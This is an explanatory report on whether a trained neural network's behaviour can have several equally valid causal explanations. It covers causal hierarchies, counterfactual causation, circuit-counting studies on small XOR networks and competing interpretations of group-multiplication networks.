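# Whether one behaviour of a learned agent can have several equally good causal explanations

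## What makes two causal explanations of one behaviour equally good

A causal explanation of a behaviour is an account of what produces it and how. The plans for a machine that people designed usually provide one, but a neural network has no such plans. It is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts slightly, over and over, until the program does well on examples. Researchers can read every weight and still not know how the network produces its behaviour. They therefore propose explanations and test them, and sometimes more than one explanation passes the tests.

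Suppose a trained network drives a small delivery robot, and the robot stops at a level crossing whenever the red lights flash. The behaviour is an input-output pattern, defined over a stated set of camera images and at a stated level of precision, in which the network receives images of flashing lights and outputs a braking command. One researcher thinks the network brakes because it detects the colour red, and another thinks it brakes because it detects flicker. The lights at a crossing are both red and flickering, so either explanation fits every recorded stop.

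The accounts based on redness and on flicker are our causal models of the robot, and they describe what leads to what inside the network. They are easily confused with the robot's own world model, which is the causal model of its surroundings that it has, or acts as if it has. The robot might act as if approaching trains switch on the lights, or as if the lights bring the trains. If it can only stop or go, it would stop under either world model. If it also had an arm that could smash the lamps, it would have a reason to use the arm only under the second. Researchers can open a network and change its parts, but they often have to infer a world model from choices alone. A later case concerns a medical agent whose choices fit two world models.

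### Three grades of agreement between causal models

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that specify how some depend on others. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition. Background variables get their values from outside the model, according to a probability distribution, and every other variable has its own equation. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the system run. The model represents this by replacing only that variable's equation with a constant. A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular past case under an intervention. We work it out by keeping the background variables at their values in that case and applying the intervention.

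The three kinds of question can have very different answers. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a made-up population in which some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and doctors mostly give a drug to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if an official forced everybody to take it, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The drug is harmful on average, and the higher survival rate among those who took it is due to which patients received it. The counterfactual question is whether the drug would have saved the untreated patients who died, and it would have saved about 2% of them.

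Two models can agree at three levels. They agree observationally if they predict the same data when nobody intervenes. They agree interventionally if they also predict the same results for every intervention, and counterfactually if they give the same answers about what would have happened in observed cases if something had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues name this hierarchy after the computer scientist Judea Pearl and associate its levels with seeing, doing and imagining.

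Two causal models can agree on every observation and still disagree about the effects of an intervention. Suppose X and Y are two lights on a panel, each on or off. In the model "X causes Y", a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X. In the model "Y causes X", the coin sets Y, and X copies Y. Under either model, the lights are on together half the time and off together the other half. Suppose we now switch X on by hand. If X causes Y, Y comes on every time, but if Y causes X, Y still follows the coin and comes on only half the time. Repeating this intervention a few times distinguishes the models, which no amount of observation could do. Ibeling and Icard (2021) note in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that observations never settle the results of all interventions unless one adds assumptions about which models to consider.

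Interventions can also fail to distinguish between causal models. For example, two models might describe a drug that nobody uses outside a trial. In the first, half of patients survive and half die, whether or not they take the drug. In the second, a quarter survive either way, a quarter die either way, a quarter survive only with the drug, and a quarter survive only without it. Under either model, a trial would find that half the patients in each arm survive. But the drug makes no difference to anybody in the first model, while in the second it saves a quarter of the patients who take it and kills another quarter. (This is Ibeling and Icard's construction, with a convenient value chosen for its free parameter.) Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation, because a causal model drawn at random has zero probability of its lower-grade facts determining all its higher-grade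 ones.

The claim that two explanations both fit the data means little unless it specifies which data. If they agree only on observational data, a single experiment could decide between them.

### Necessity, sufficiency and a lamp with two switches

Picking out the cause of an event within a single model is a separate problem from whether models agree. The usual starting point is counterfactual dependence, which means that the effect would not have occurred, or would have differed, had the cause been different. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces its history. To judge what would have happened without some event, Lewis considers the possible worlds most like ours in which the event is missing. Roughly, one keeps the past as it was, removes the event and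 lets the laws of nature run on. This rules out reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause, such as arguing that if the barometer had not fallen, the air pressure must have been higher, and so the storm would not have occurred.

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour would not have happened without it. Lawyers use the same idea, the but-for test, to decide whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's act. A component, or a set of components, is sufficient if it produces the behaviour on its own under stated conditions. The conditions matter because, for example, a switch that normally lights a lamp can't do so during a power cut.

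A lamp is wired in series with two switches, A and B, so that current must pass through both. When both are closed, the lamp is on, and opening either one turns it off. Each closed switch is necessary but not sufficient without the other, so the but-for test identifies both as causes, and this case poses no problem for any theory of causation.

If the switches are instead wired in parallel, either can carry the current alone. When both are closed, opening only A or only B leaves the lamp on. By the but-for test, neither switch is a cause, although the lamp is lit because of them. This is overdetermination, in which two causes are present and each would have been enough.

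In the last wiring, A carries the current and B is a backup relay that closes only if A opens. The lamp is on with A closed and B open. If A opens, B closes and the lamp stays on, so the but-for test again identifies no cause. Unlike in the parallel wiring, however, current flows only through A. This is called preemption, where one cause produces the effect and a backup would produce it if the first failed.

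Lewis handled preemption with chains of dependence. The current in A's branch depends on A being closed. The light depends on that current, because if the current had failed while A stayed closed, the relay would not have moved. Each link depends on the one before it, so A is a cause even though the light does not depend on A directly. Chains do not help with the parallel wiring, but Lewis thought such cases were poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them.

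The repair most used today comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who work with equations rather than possible worlds. There are three versions. The simplest is in Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. A setting of one or more variables is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The setting and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables such that, if one holds them at their actual values and changes the putative cause, the outcome no longer occurs.
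3. No smaller part of the putative cause would do as well.

The most important condition is the middle one, which *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) summarises by saying that a cause is a but-for cause once some fact that was actually true is held fixed. In the backup wiring, relay B was in fact open. If we hold B open and then open A, the lamp goes out, so A is a cause. The same test does not make the backup a cause. If we add a variable for whether the backup relay is armed, and then disarm it, A still carries the current and the lamp stays on, whatever else we hold at its actual value.

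The versions of the definition give different results for the parallel wiring. Both switches were actually closed, so the 2015 definition does not allow B to be held open while testing A. Only the pair "A closed and B closed" counts as a cause, and Halpern calls each switch part of a cause. The 2001 and 2005 versions permit some departures from the actual values, so under them each switch is a cause by itself. Halpern claims that a definition can prove useful, but does not claim to know a convincing way to show that one is right.

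A couple of objections to counterfactual accounts matter for networks. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that these accounts handle overdetermination and preemption only by giving wrong answers elsewhere, particularly about switches. In an example Halpern discusses, an engineer flips the points on a railway, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives either way. Most people think the flip did not cause the arrival. But suppose the model has one variable for "the train went left" and another for "the train went right". If we hold the left-hand variable at its actual value of "no" and undo the flip, the train never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. The equations are almost the same as those for the backup lamp. Halpern answers that it is abnormal for a train to stay off the left track when the points lead there, and that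 we should discount abnormal scenarios. That may be right, but then an armed relay that fails to close is not very normal either. And if the model has a single variable for which track the train took, the flip is not a cause, so what counts as a cause depends on the variables somebody chose to put in the model.

The other objection concerns doses. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017), Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under the 2015 definition, Jane's poison is not even part of a cause of Bob's death if Julie could have given nothing. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane's poison does become part of a cause, although everyone acted the same way. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why this should depend on options that Julie did not take. Components inside a network often add up contributions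 from many earlier ones, so doses are frequently a closer comparison than switches.

### Why a deterministic network can still have several explanations

Determinism means that the current state of the variables completely fixes the next state. A trained network is deterministic, since its input and weights fix its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate the network from the system around it. For instance, a language model turns a text into probabilities for the next word or word-piece, and the system then often picks one at random. Only this last step involves chance. A later case deals with the problem of what the system would otherwise have picked.

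When an effect depends on chance, the but-for test can fail even without a backup cause. Lewis imagined a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, with a dial that sets how likely an explosion is. Somebody turns the dial up and the bomb goes off. Turning the dial up was a cause of the explosion, but it is false that the bomb would not have exploded otherwise, because it might have. Lewis therefore required only that the chance of the effect would have been much lower without the cause.

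Determinism removes that difficulty. Ibeling and Icard show that in a fully deterministic model, the results of interventions settle every counterfactual. The two models of the drug trial could differ because "half survive" leaves open which patients survive under which treatment. If every intervention has exactly one outcome, nothing of that sort is left open. Pearl points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that nobody can take patients who received a drug and re-run the experiment on them without it. Researchers can, however, re-run a network on the same input as often as they like, with one number changed.

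At the lowest level, a network has a single correct causal explanation, which is the full list of its weights and the operations on them. But that list doesn't help anyone understand the network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches the goal, and the physical or numerical implementation of the algorithm. We know essentially everything about a network's implementation, but the explanations people want are about algorithms. To get from the implementation to an algorithm, somebody has to decide which groups of numbers count as one variable and which ranges of those numbers count as which value, and the fact that the network is deterministic doesn't settle those choices.

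Suppose a network outputs 1 exactly when three inputs P, Q and R are all 1. One algorithm first computes whether P and Q are both 1, then checks R. Another first computes whether Q and R are both 1, then checks P. The two algorithms give the same output on every input and differ only in their intermediate variable, which is "P and Q" in the first and "Q and R" in the second. Interventions on the middle of the network could tell them apart if some part of the network clearly carries one of these variables and no part carries the other. If each variable can be matched to some group of activations, the experiments may support both algorithms.

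The same few terms recur in all the cases about mechanisms. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. An activation is the number a component outputs for a particular input. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input, so the rest of the network runs as if that component had processed the other input.

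Both are interventions in the sense defined above, and ablating a single component amounts to a but-for test on it, with the same weakness when causes are redundant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require that, for activations to count as representing a property of the input, performance should drop when the information about that property is removed from them. This is reasonable for a component wired in series with the rest. But if a component has a duplicate in parallel, or a backup that takes over, performance may not drop at all, and a researcher could wrongly rule out a working part. Real networks do have such redundancy, as the GPT-2 case shows.

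### Rival explanations and compatible ones

In this report, an explanation is adequate if it meets every criterion set in advance for the case. Two explanations are equally good when both are adequate by the same criteria, over the same inputs and at the same precision. Two explanations are rivals if they explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail and cannot both be true, so equally good explanations need not be rivals. Underdetermination, which many papers call non-identifiability, occurs when two or more rivals fit the evidence and meet the criteria.

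Many explanations that look different are compatible. "The lamp is on because somebody wanted to read" and "the lamp is on because switch A is closed" can both be true, as can an account of a network's algorithm and an account of the arithmetic underneath. Explanations can also differ in precision without conflicting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one only ever interprets a network at a given scale of precision, and they add that the choice of precision measure also depends on one's goal. Somebody who wants to steer a model roughly may be content with an account that would be useless for guaranteeing its safety.

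Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) try to screen out these easy cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They count explanations as incompatible if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network but posit either different algorithms for the same behaviour or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This is a sensible working rule, but explanations that are incompatible in this sense can still both be true. Whether adequate explanations are rivals depends on how strong each claim is. In the parallel lamp example, "current through A is enough to light it" and "current through B is enough to light it" are both true, and they become rivals only if each adds the word "only". A network might likewise carry out one algorithm in two places, and then two circuits that each reproduce the behaviour would not contradict each other.

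People disagree about whether Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are rival accounts of the same physical systems. Both can describe a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from rest. In Lagrangian mechanics, we describe the weight by its position and velocity. We subtract the potential energy from the kinetic energy, add up the result over time, and look for the path on which small changes leave that total unaltered to first order. This gives the rule that m times the acceleration equals −kx. In Hamiltonian mechanics, we describe the weight by its position and momentum p. From the total energy, p²/2m + kx²/2, we derive that position changes at the rate p/m and momentum changes at the rate −kx. The predicted motion is the same. The two descriptions also agree about interventions once we translate between them, since a hammer tap that alters the velocity alters the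 momentum in proportion. For ordinary mechanical systems, there is a standard recipe for this translation.

The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics can be seen as one theory in two notations, in which case a physicist should use whichever makes the problem easier. Some philosophers instead think the formulations imply that the world has different structures, so at most one can be right. They disagree about which one it is. Jill North argued in 2009 for the Hamiltonian formulation because it needs less structure, while Erik Curiel argued in 2014 that classical mechanics is Lagrangian and not Hamiltonian.

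Research on networks is divided in the same way. Explanatory pluralists, as Méloux and colleagues summarise them, hold that the world is too complex for any single comprehensive explanation, and that several can coexist because they serve different goals or simplify in different ways. Others assume that a given behaviour has one explanation and that research should find it. Méloux and colleagues think much work on networks takes this for granted, partly because people like a coherent story and are uncomfortable with an open question. That would explain why people believe the assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false.

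Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the assumption a more principled form. They posit a unique "ur-explanation", the idealised account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. A proposed explanation is then faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer, and matching the outputs is not enough. This rules out many plausible but false explanations and means that a proposed explanation can be shown to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. The two claims are consistent if there is one thing to describe and many good descriptions of it. But unique activations do not by themselves guarantee a unique higher-level explanation. A faithful explanation has to match the activations "closely", in a vocabulary much smaller than the activations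 themselves, and different choices of vocabulary and closeness can allow several algorithms to qualify, as before.

Pluralists also face a difficulty, though. They can accept both Lagrange's and Hamilton's descriptions of the spring because every intervention in one has a counterpart in the other, with the same result. Two explanations of a network often lack this correspondence. They put different variables in different places and predict different results for some internal experiment, even if nobody has run it yet. In those cases, saying that they serve different purposes does not reconcile them. Somebody has to run the experiment or explain why the criteria did not require it.

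## A small XOR network with tens of thousands of explanations

Researchers who find one good explanation of a network's behaviour usually stop looking, so they don't learn how many others would have passed the same tests. Counting them requires a network small enough for a computer to try every candidate. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of this size on XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They wanted to know whether only one explanation would meet the criteria used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms that people can follow.

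Their main example has two hidden layers (the layers between the inputs and the output) with three neurons in each. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. The network has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which to keep and which to delete. XOR has only four possible inputs, so four runs are enough to check what any cut-down version does.

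### Finding the circuit first or the algorithm first

An explanation of this kind specifies which algorithm the network runs and which parts of the network run it. Researchers may look for either one first.

Some methods find a circuit and then interpret it. They remove parts of the network and compare the outputs of the remaining part, the circuit, with those of the full network. Circuit error measures the difference and is zero for a perfect circuit. They then assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in the circuit. This assignment is a consistent mapping if we can sort each neuron's activations into "true" and "false" so that, on every input, the neuron has the value its gate would compute from the values feeding into it.

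Others propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. They match each of the algorithm's intermediate variables to some neurons and test the match with interchange interventions. In each intervention, they replace the matched neurons' activations with those from a second input, make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

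Both tests are easy to do by hand on a network with two inputs, A and B, and only two hidden neurons. Neuron H1 outputs A + B. Neuron H2 outputs A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The network outputs H1 − 2 × H2, and anything above 0.5 counts as true.

| A | B | H1 | H2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If we treat 0 as false for both neurons and anything higher as true, then H1 computes "A or B", H2 computes "A and B", and the output is true exactly when H1 is true and H2 is not. This mapping is consistent and gives the algorithm "(A or B) and not (A and B)".

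But we can also sort H1's activations differently, with 1 as true and both 0 and 2 as false. H1 then computes XOR by itself, and the output copies it. This interpretation also fits every row of the table. We could exclude it by requiring every "true" activation to be higher than every "false" one, but that requirement doesn't follow from the table.

An interchange intervention does distinguish the two algorithms. We run the network on (0, 0) but give H1 the activation it has on (1, 1), which is 2. H2 stays at 0, so the output is 2, or true. In the first algorithm, the corresponding swap makes "A or B" true and leaves "A and B" false, so the output is true, matching the network. In the copying algorithm, the swap gives the XOR variable its value on (1, 1), which is false, so the predicted output is false. There are 16 ways to choose the input we run and the input we take the activation from.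 The first algorithm agrees with the network on all 16 swaps of H1 and all 16 swaps of H2. The copying algorithm agrees on only 11 of the 16 swaps of H1, an IIA of 69%.

### How many explanations pass

In the network with two layers of three neurons, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543. They then searched in the other order, starting from only two algorithms for XOR, and found 159 perfect minimal mappings. A mapping is perfect if its IIA is 100%, and minimal if every neuron in it is needed for the match. Interventions, which eliminated the copying algorithm in the two-neuron example, still left 159 candidates here.

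As layer width increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Longer training and added noise did not eliminate the multiple explanations.

These numbers probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. Some of the circuits may be compatible, like the two switches wired in parallel. A long list of interpretations can also contain near-duplicates. If we swap the labels "true" and "false" on H2, for example, AND becomes "not both", and the algorithm looks different although the computation is the same. We need a rule for when two interpretations are the same before we can count real rivals. Sun and Toneva (2026) address a version of this problem in *Tracking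 Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, where they ask how to tell whether two different networks share an interpretation. They note that the field lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation.

Still, the 45,543 interpretations are unlikely to all be one explanation in different notation. Some describe different algorithms, and an interpretation in which a neuron computes OR predicts different results for some swaps than one in which it computes XOR.

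XOR may also tell us little about other tasks. With only four inputs, a neuron has at most four different activations, so it is easy to find a logic gate that fits them. A harder task gives an explanation more chances to fail. When a network had to learn several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because the network had fewer redundant neurons, but it stayed above one. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in part of a network that classifies handwritten digits.

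A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, varied the training of small networks on Boolean tasks to see when equivalent circuits appear. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more of them. Task complexity was also a strong predictor. As tasks got simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits. This fits the fall in counts for networks that learned several gates. It also suggests that some of the circuits are variations on a single mechanism.

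The XOR result is therefore most useful as a counterexample. It shows that meeting these criteria doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, even in about the easiest setting possible. It can't be used to estimate how many explanations a large language model's behaviour has. Large models have far more room for redundancy, which would tend to raise the number, but they also do much harder things, which would tend to lower it. An estimate needs evidence from the models themselves. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), discussed in a later case, reports circuits in language models that do the same task with little overlap, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) concludes that structurally distinct circuits in the Pythia family of language models carry out the same computation.

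### Choosing the smallest circuit

An obvious response is to prefer the smallest circuit that works, since researchers tend to regard smaller circuits as easier to interpret. But "smallest" has several meanings, which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates with a network of six parts. The first part carries the input B, the second and third both carry A, the fourth and fifth both carry "A xor B", and the sixth is always 0. The output is true when an odd number of the parts are true. The two copies of A cancel out, as do the two copies of "A xor B", so the output always equals B.

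The weakest kind of minimality requires only that a circuit contain some part whose removal breaks it. The whole network qualifies, since removing the first part breaks it. Local minimality requires that removing any single part break the circuit. The first three parts pass this test, even though the second and third cancel and can be removed together. Subset-minimality rules this out by requiring that removing any set of parts break the circuit. The second and fourth parts together are subset-minimal, since A combined with "A xor B" gives B. There are four such pairs, because the third part can replace the second and the fifth can replace the fourth. The smallest working circuit is the first part alone.

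Ordinary search methods may not come close to finding it. A common one starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time, leaving a part out if the output stays the same. Here it would remove the sixth part and then stop at five, because removing any one of those changes the output. Hadad and colleagues prove that this search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The six-part network doesn't meet that condition, since the first part works alone but not together with the second.

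A perfect search for the smallest circuit would find a unique one in this example, but that circuit probably wouldn't explain the network. It contains only the first part, which has no special role in producing the output, since flipping any of the six parts flips the output. The search would pick the first part only because it happens to give the right output by itself once we delete the others. When several circuits are equally small, we can't use size to choose between them.

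A circuit can also be small because the test it had to pass was easy. Hadad and colleagues extracted circuits from image-recognition networks in two ways. One method checked the circuit on sampled images, and the other proved that the circuit's output stayed close to the full network's on every image in a small neighbourhood of the samples. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the circuits averaged 12.6 neurons with the sampling method and 15.8 with the proof method. Only about 19% of the circuits found by sampling stayed close to the full network over the whole neighbourhood.

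Researchers can instead encourage sparsity in the network itself during training, hoping to leave fewer circuits to choose from. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found only a weak correlation between such methods and uniqueness.

### Requiring the excluded parts to be idle

The six-part network suggests a stricter standard. Anyone who claims that a circuit is the explanation should have to show that the parts outside it make no difference to the behaviour.

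In "Which Circuit is it?", a series on the forum LessWrong, a user named unruly abstractions tried tests of this sort on another small XOR network. Circuits 34 and 44 had matched the full network about equally well, even on noisy inputs and inputs far outside the usual range. In *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, the author changed activations inside the circuits, keeping them within their normal range, and circuit 34 predicted the effect on the full network slightly better. The author then changed activations outside the circuits. Both circuits passed when these values were normal, because the changes had little effect, but every candidate circuit failed when the values were extreme.

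The last result doesn't show that the excluded neurons contribute to the network's ordinary behaviour, because the network never produces those extreme values in ordinary use. But the result would matter to somebody who wanted a guarantee that nothing outside the circuit could interfere.

The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, mixes activations from two inputs in one run, taking the circuit's from one input and the rest of the network's from the other. This gives four scores:

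- Sufficiency: the circuit's original activations restore the original output, even though the rest of the network has changed.
- Necessity: changing the circuit's activations destroys the original output, even though the rest has not changed.
- Completeness: the rest of the network can't restore the original output without the circuit.
- Independence: changing the rest of the network leaves the original output alone.

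Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only circuit 34 came top on completeness and independence. Testing the parts each circuit left out therefore separated the candidates. This is an improvement on comparing outputs, although the evidence comes from one small network and four inputs. The tests also showed only which neurons belong in the circuit, because versions of circuit 34 keep different connections between the same neurons and the top versions all had the same scores.

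Hadad and colleagues have a more rigorous version of the idleness test. They let the excluded parts take any activations that the network could produce on a range of inputs, and prove that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance. On the digit network, only 58% of circuits found by setting the excluded parts to zero met this standard. The circuits found by proof all met it, and were slightly smaller on average, with 17 neurons against 20. However, each took about 12 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second, and current proof methods can't handle the largest models.

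In some cases, the idleness requirement leaves only one explanation. Suppose two neurons both copy an input, and the output is true if either neuron is true. Each neuron alone is a perfect circuit if we set the other to zero. But if the excluded neuron can take any value it sometimes has, it can make the output true when the input is false. Only the circuit with both neurons meets the requirement, which seems right because the network uses both.

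With three copies, the ambiguity can come back. Suppose three neurons copy the input and the output follows the majority. Any two of them determine the output whatever the third does, so the third can provably be left out. Since we can leave out any one of the three, there are three equally small circuits of two neurons each.

### Whether prediction and control need a unique explanation

Méloux and colleagues also consider changing what we expect of an explanation. They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if the aim is to predict or control a network, but that having several is a problem if the aim is to understand it. They leave open the more pessimistic possibility that unique explanations are unattainable without further constraints.

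As long as nobody changes the network, it doesn't seem to matter which of the 85 perfect circuits we use to predict its output, since they all give the right output on all four inputs.

Explanations are harder to rely on for controlling a network. The copying algorithm for the two-neuron network predicted every output correctly but was wrong about the effect of 5 of the 16 swaps of H1, so someone who used it to steer the network would sometimes get the opposite of what they wanted. Choosing explanations by IIA helps, but only with the kinds of intervention that were tested.

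Turning a behaviour off is harder still. A person who knows only about switch A in the parallel lamp can turn the lamp on but not off. Hadad and colleagues prove a general version of this. If adding parts never breaks a working circuit, then the smallest set of parts that blocks every working circuit is the smallest set containing at least one part of each. To be sure of disabling a behaviour, someone therefore needs to know all the circuits that could produce it, or at least enough to block every one. This doesn't require the behaviour to have a unique explanation, but knowing just one of many explanations isn't enough.

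### Treating explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has similar false discoveries with a deeper cause.

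Researchers replaced the trained weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. The probe could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. Explanations of random networks can also pass the usual tests of circuits and algorithms.

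As a remedy, they propose running the same method on randomised copies of the network and counting how often a copy does as well as the original. When they applied this test to the trained BERT, every layer beat random guessing on the film reviews by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. The middle layers still passed for parts of speech. With only 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 5%, so a layer passes at the usual threshold only if it beats every copy. A failure is therefore weak evidence that the layer has learned nothing about the property.

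This test screens out explanations that would fit anything. It can't choose between two explanations that both beat the random networks, and Méloux and colleagues themselves call it a very low bar. They trace the deeper trouble to underdetermination, and propose that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate of something unknown, in the way that a poll estimates a vote. Before starting, researchers would specify three things: the questions the explanation has to answer about the network, the class of explanations they will consider, and a measure of error. Each candidate then has an expected error,

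L(e) = the average, over the questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where e is the candidate and D is the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest expected error, apart from differences that everybody has agreed to ignore. This leaves room for pluralism, since people can choose different tasks, but once they have fixed the task, which explanation is best is an objective matter.

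In the XOR search, the questions are what the network outputs on each of the four inputs, the candidates are all its circuits, and the error is how often a circuit's outputs differ from the network's. Because 85 candidates have zero error, the task is not identifiable. More data of the same kind can't help, since the sample already contains every possible input. We could reduce the number of tied candidates only by asking different questions, such as what happens when we alter the excluded neurons, or by considering a narrower class of candidates.

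Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report this uncertainty, either as a set of explanations consistent with the evidence or as a probability for each one. Assigning probabilities requires a prior, which is a judgement of how plausible each explanation was before the evidence came in. They give a preference for sparse explanations as an example. But the 85 circuits all fit the evidence perfectly, so the evidence changes their probabilities by the same factor. If a sparse circuit ends up ten times as probable as a dense one, the whole difference comes from the prior.

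## Three published explanations of networks that multiply group elements

Méloux and colleagues used a computer to search for explanations that fit one network. Researchers have also published conflicting explanations after studying the same kind of network, in this case small networks that learn to combine permutations. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks multiply matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) found no such multiplication and concluded that the networks sort permutations into classes called cosets. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed.

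A permutation is a rearrangement, such as swapping the first two of five books on a shelf. The network receives two permutations of five objects and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The network gives each of the 120 permutations a score, and the one with the highest score is its answer.

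### Groups, cosets and representations

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the set. One member changes nothing when combined with any other, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and when combining three or more members, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair we combine first. The permutations of five objects form a group called S5. The hours on a clock form another, with addition as the rule.

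The group S3 consists of the six permutations of three objects. If the objects are the corners of an equilateral triangle, the permutations are the triangle's symmetries: doing nothing, two rotations, and three reflections that each swap two corners.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For example, the two permutations that leave corner 3 in place, which are doing nothing and swapping corners 1 and 2, form a subgroup. If we follow both with the same permutation, we get a coset of this subgroup. There are three cosets, and each contains the two permutations that send corner 3 to a particular place.

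A representation assigns a matrix to every member of the group, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. Each symmetry of the triangle rotates or reflects the plane, so a 2×2 matrix can describe it. A representation is irreducible if we can't split it into separate representations on smaller spaces. S5 has seven irreducible representations. One of them, the standard representation, uses 4×4 matrices that permute five points in four-dimensional space, all the same distance apart.

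### The circuit for even and odd permutations

The simplest useful representation has 1×1 matrices, which are numbers. It assigns +1 to even permutations, which we can build from an even number of swaps, and −1 to odd permutations. This number is the permutation's sign. Combining two permutations multiplies their signs.

The networks compute the sign with neurons that apply a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. Write s(x) and s(y) for the signs of the two inputs and s(z) for the sign of a possible answer z. Apart from an overall scale, Wu and colleagues give the circuit's score for z as

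s(z) × [1 − ReLU(s(x) − s(y)) − ReLU(s(y) − s(x))].

Each ReLU is one neuron, and the 1 comes from the bias, a term that the network adds whatever the input.

- If x and y have equal signs, both differences are 0 and neither neuron responds. The bracket is 1, which is right because two even or two odd permutations combine into an even one.
- If x and y have unequal signs, one difference is 2 and the other is −2. One neuron outputs 2 and the other outputs 0, so the bracket is 1 − 2 = −1. This is also right, because an even and an odd permutation combine into an odd one.

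The bracket therefore always equals the sign of the combined permutation. Multiplying it by s(z) gives a score of +1 to the 60 answers with the correct sign and −1 to the other 60.

Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues both found sign neurons, and the two teams agree about what these neurons do. We can describe it as multiplying 1×1 matrices or as sorting permutations into the two cosets of the even subgroup. The teams disagree about the larger circuits that choose among the remaining 60 answers.

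### Matrices or cosets

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for x and y and multiplies them to get the matrix for the combined permutation. It then multiplies this by the matrix that undoes z and adds up the diagonal of the result. This sum, called the trace, is highest when the two matrices cancel and nothing moves. For example, the trace of a rotation of the plane by an angle θ is 2 cos θ, which peaks when θ is 0.

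Several kinds of evidence came from a network trained on S5. The traces of only two representations, the sign and the standard one, explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The table that turns each input into numbers could have varied in 120 independent directions but used only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4×4 matrix. Removing the part of the activations that corresponded to the combined 4×4 matrix raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

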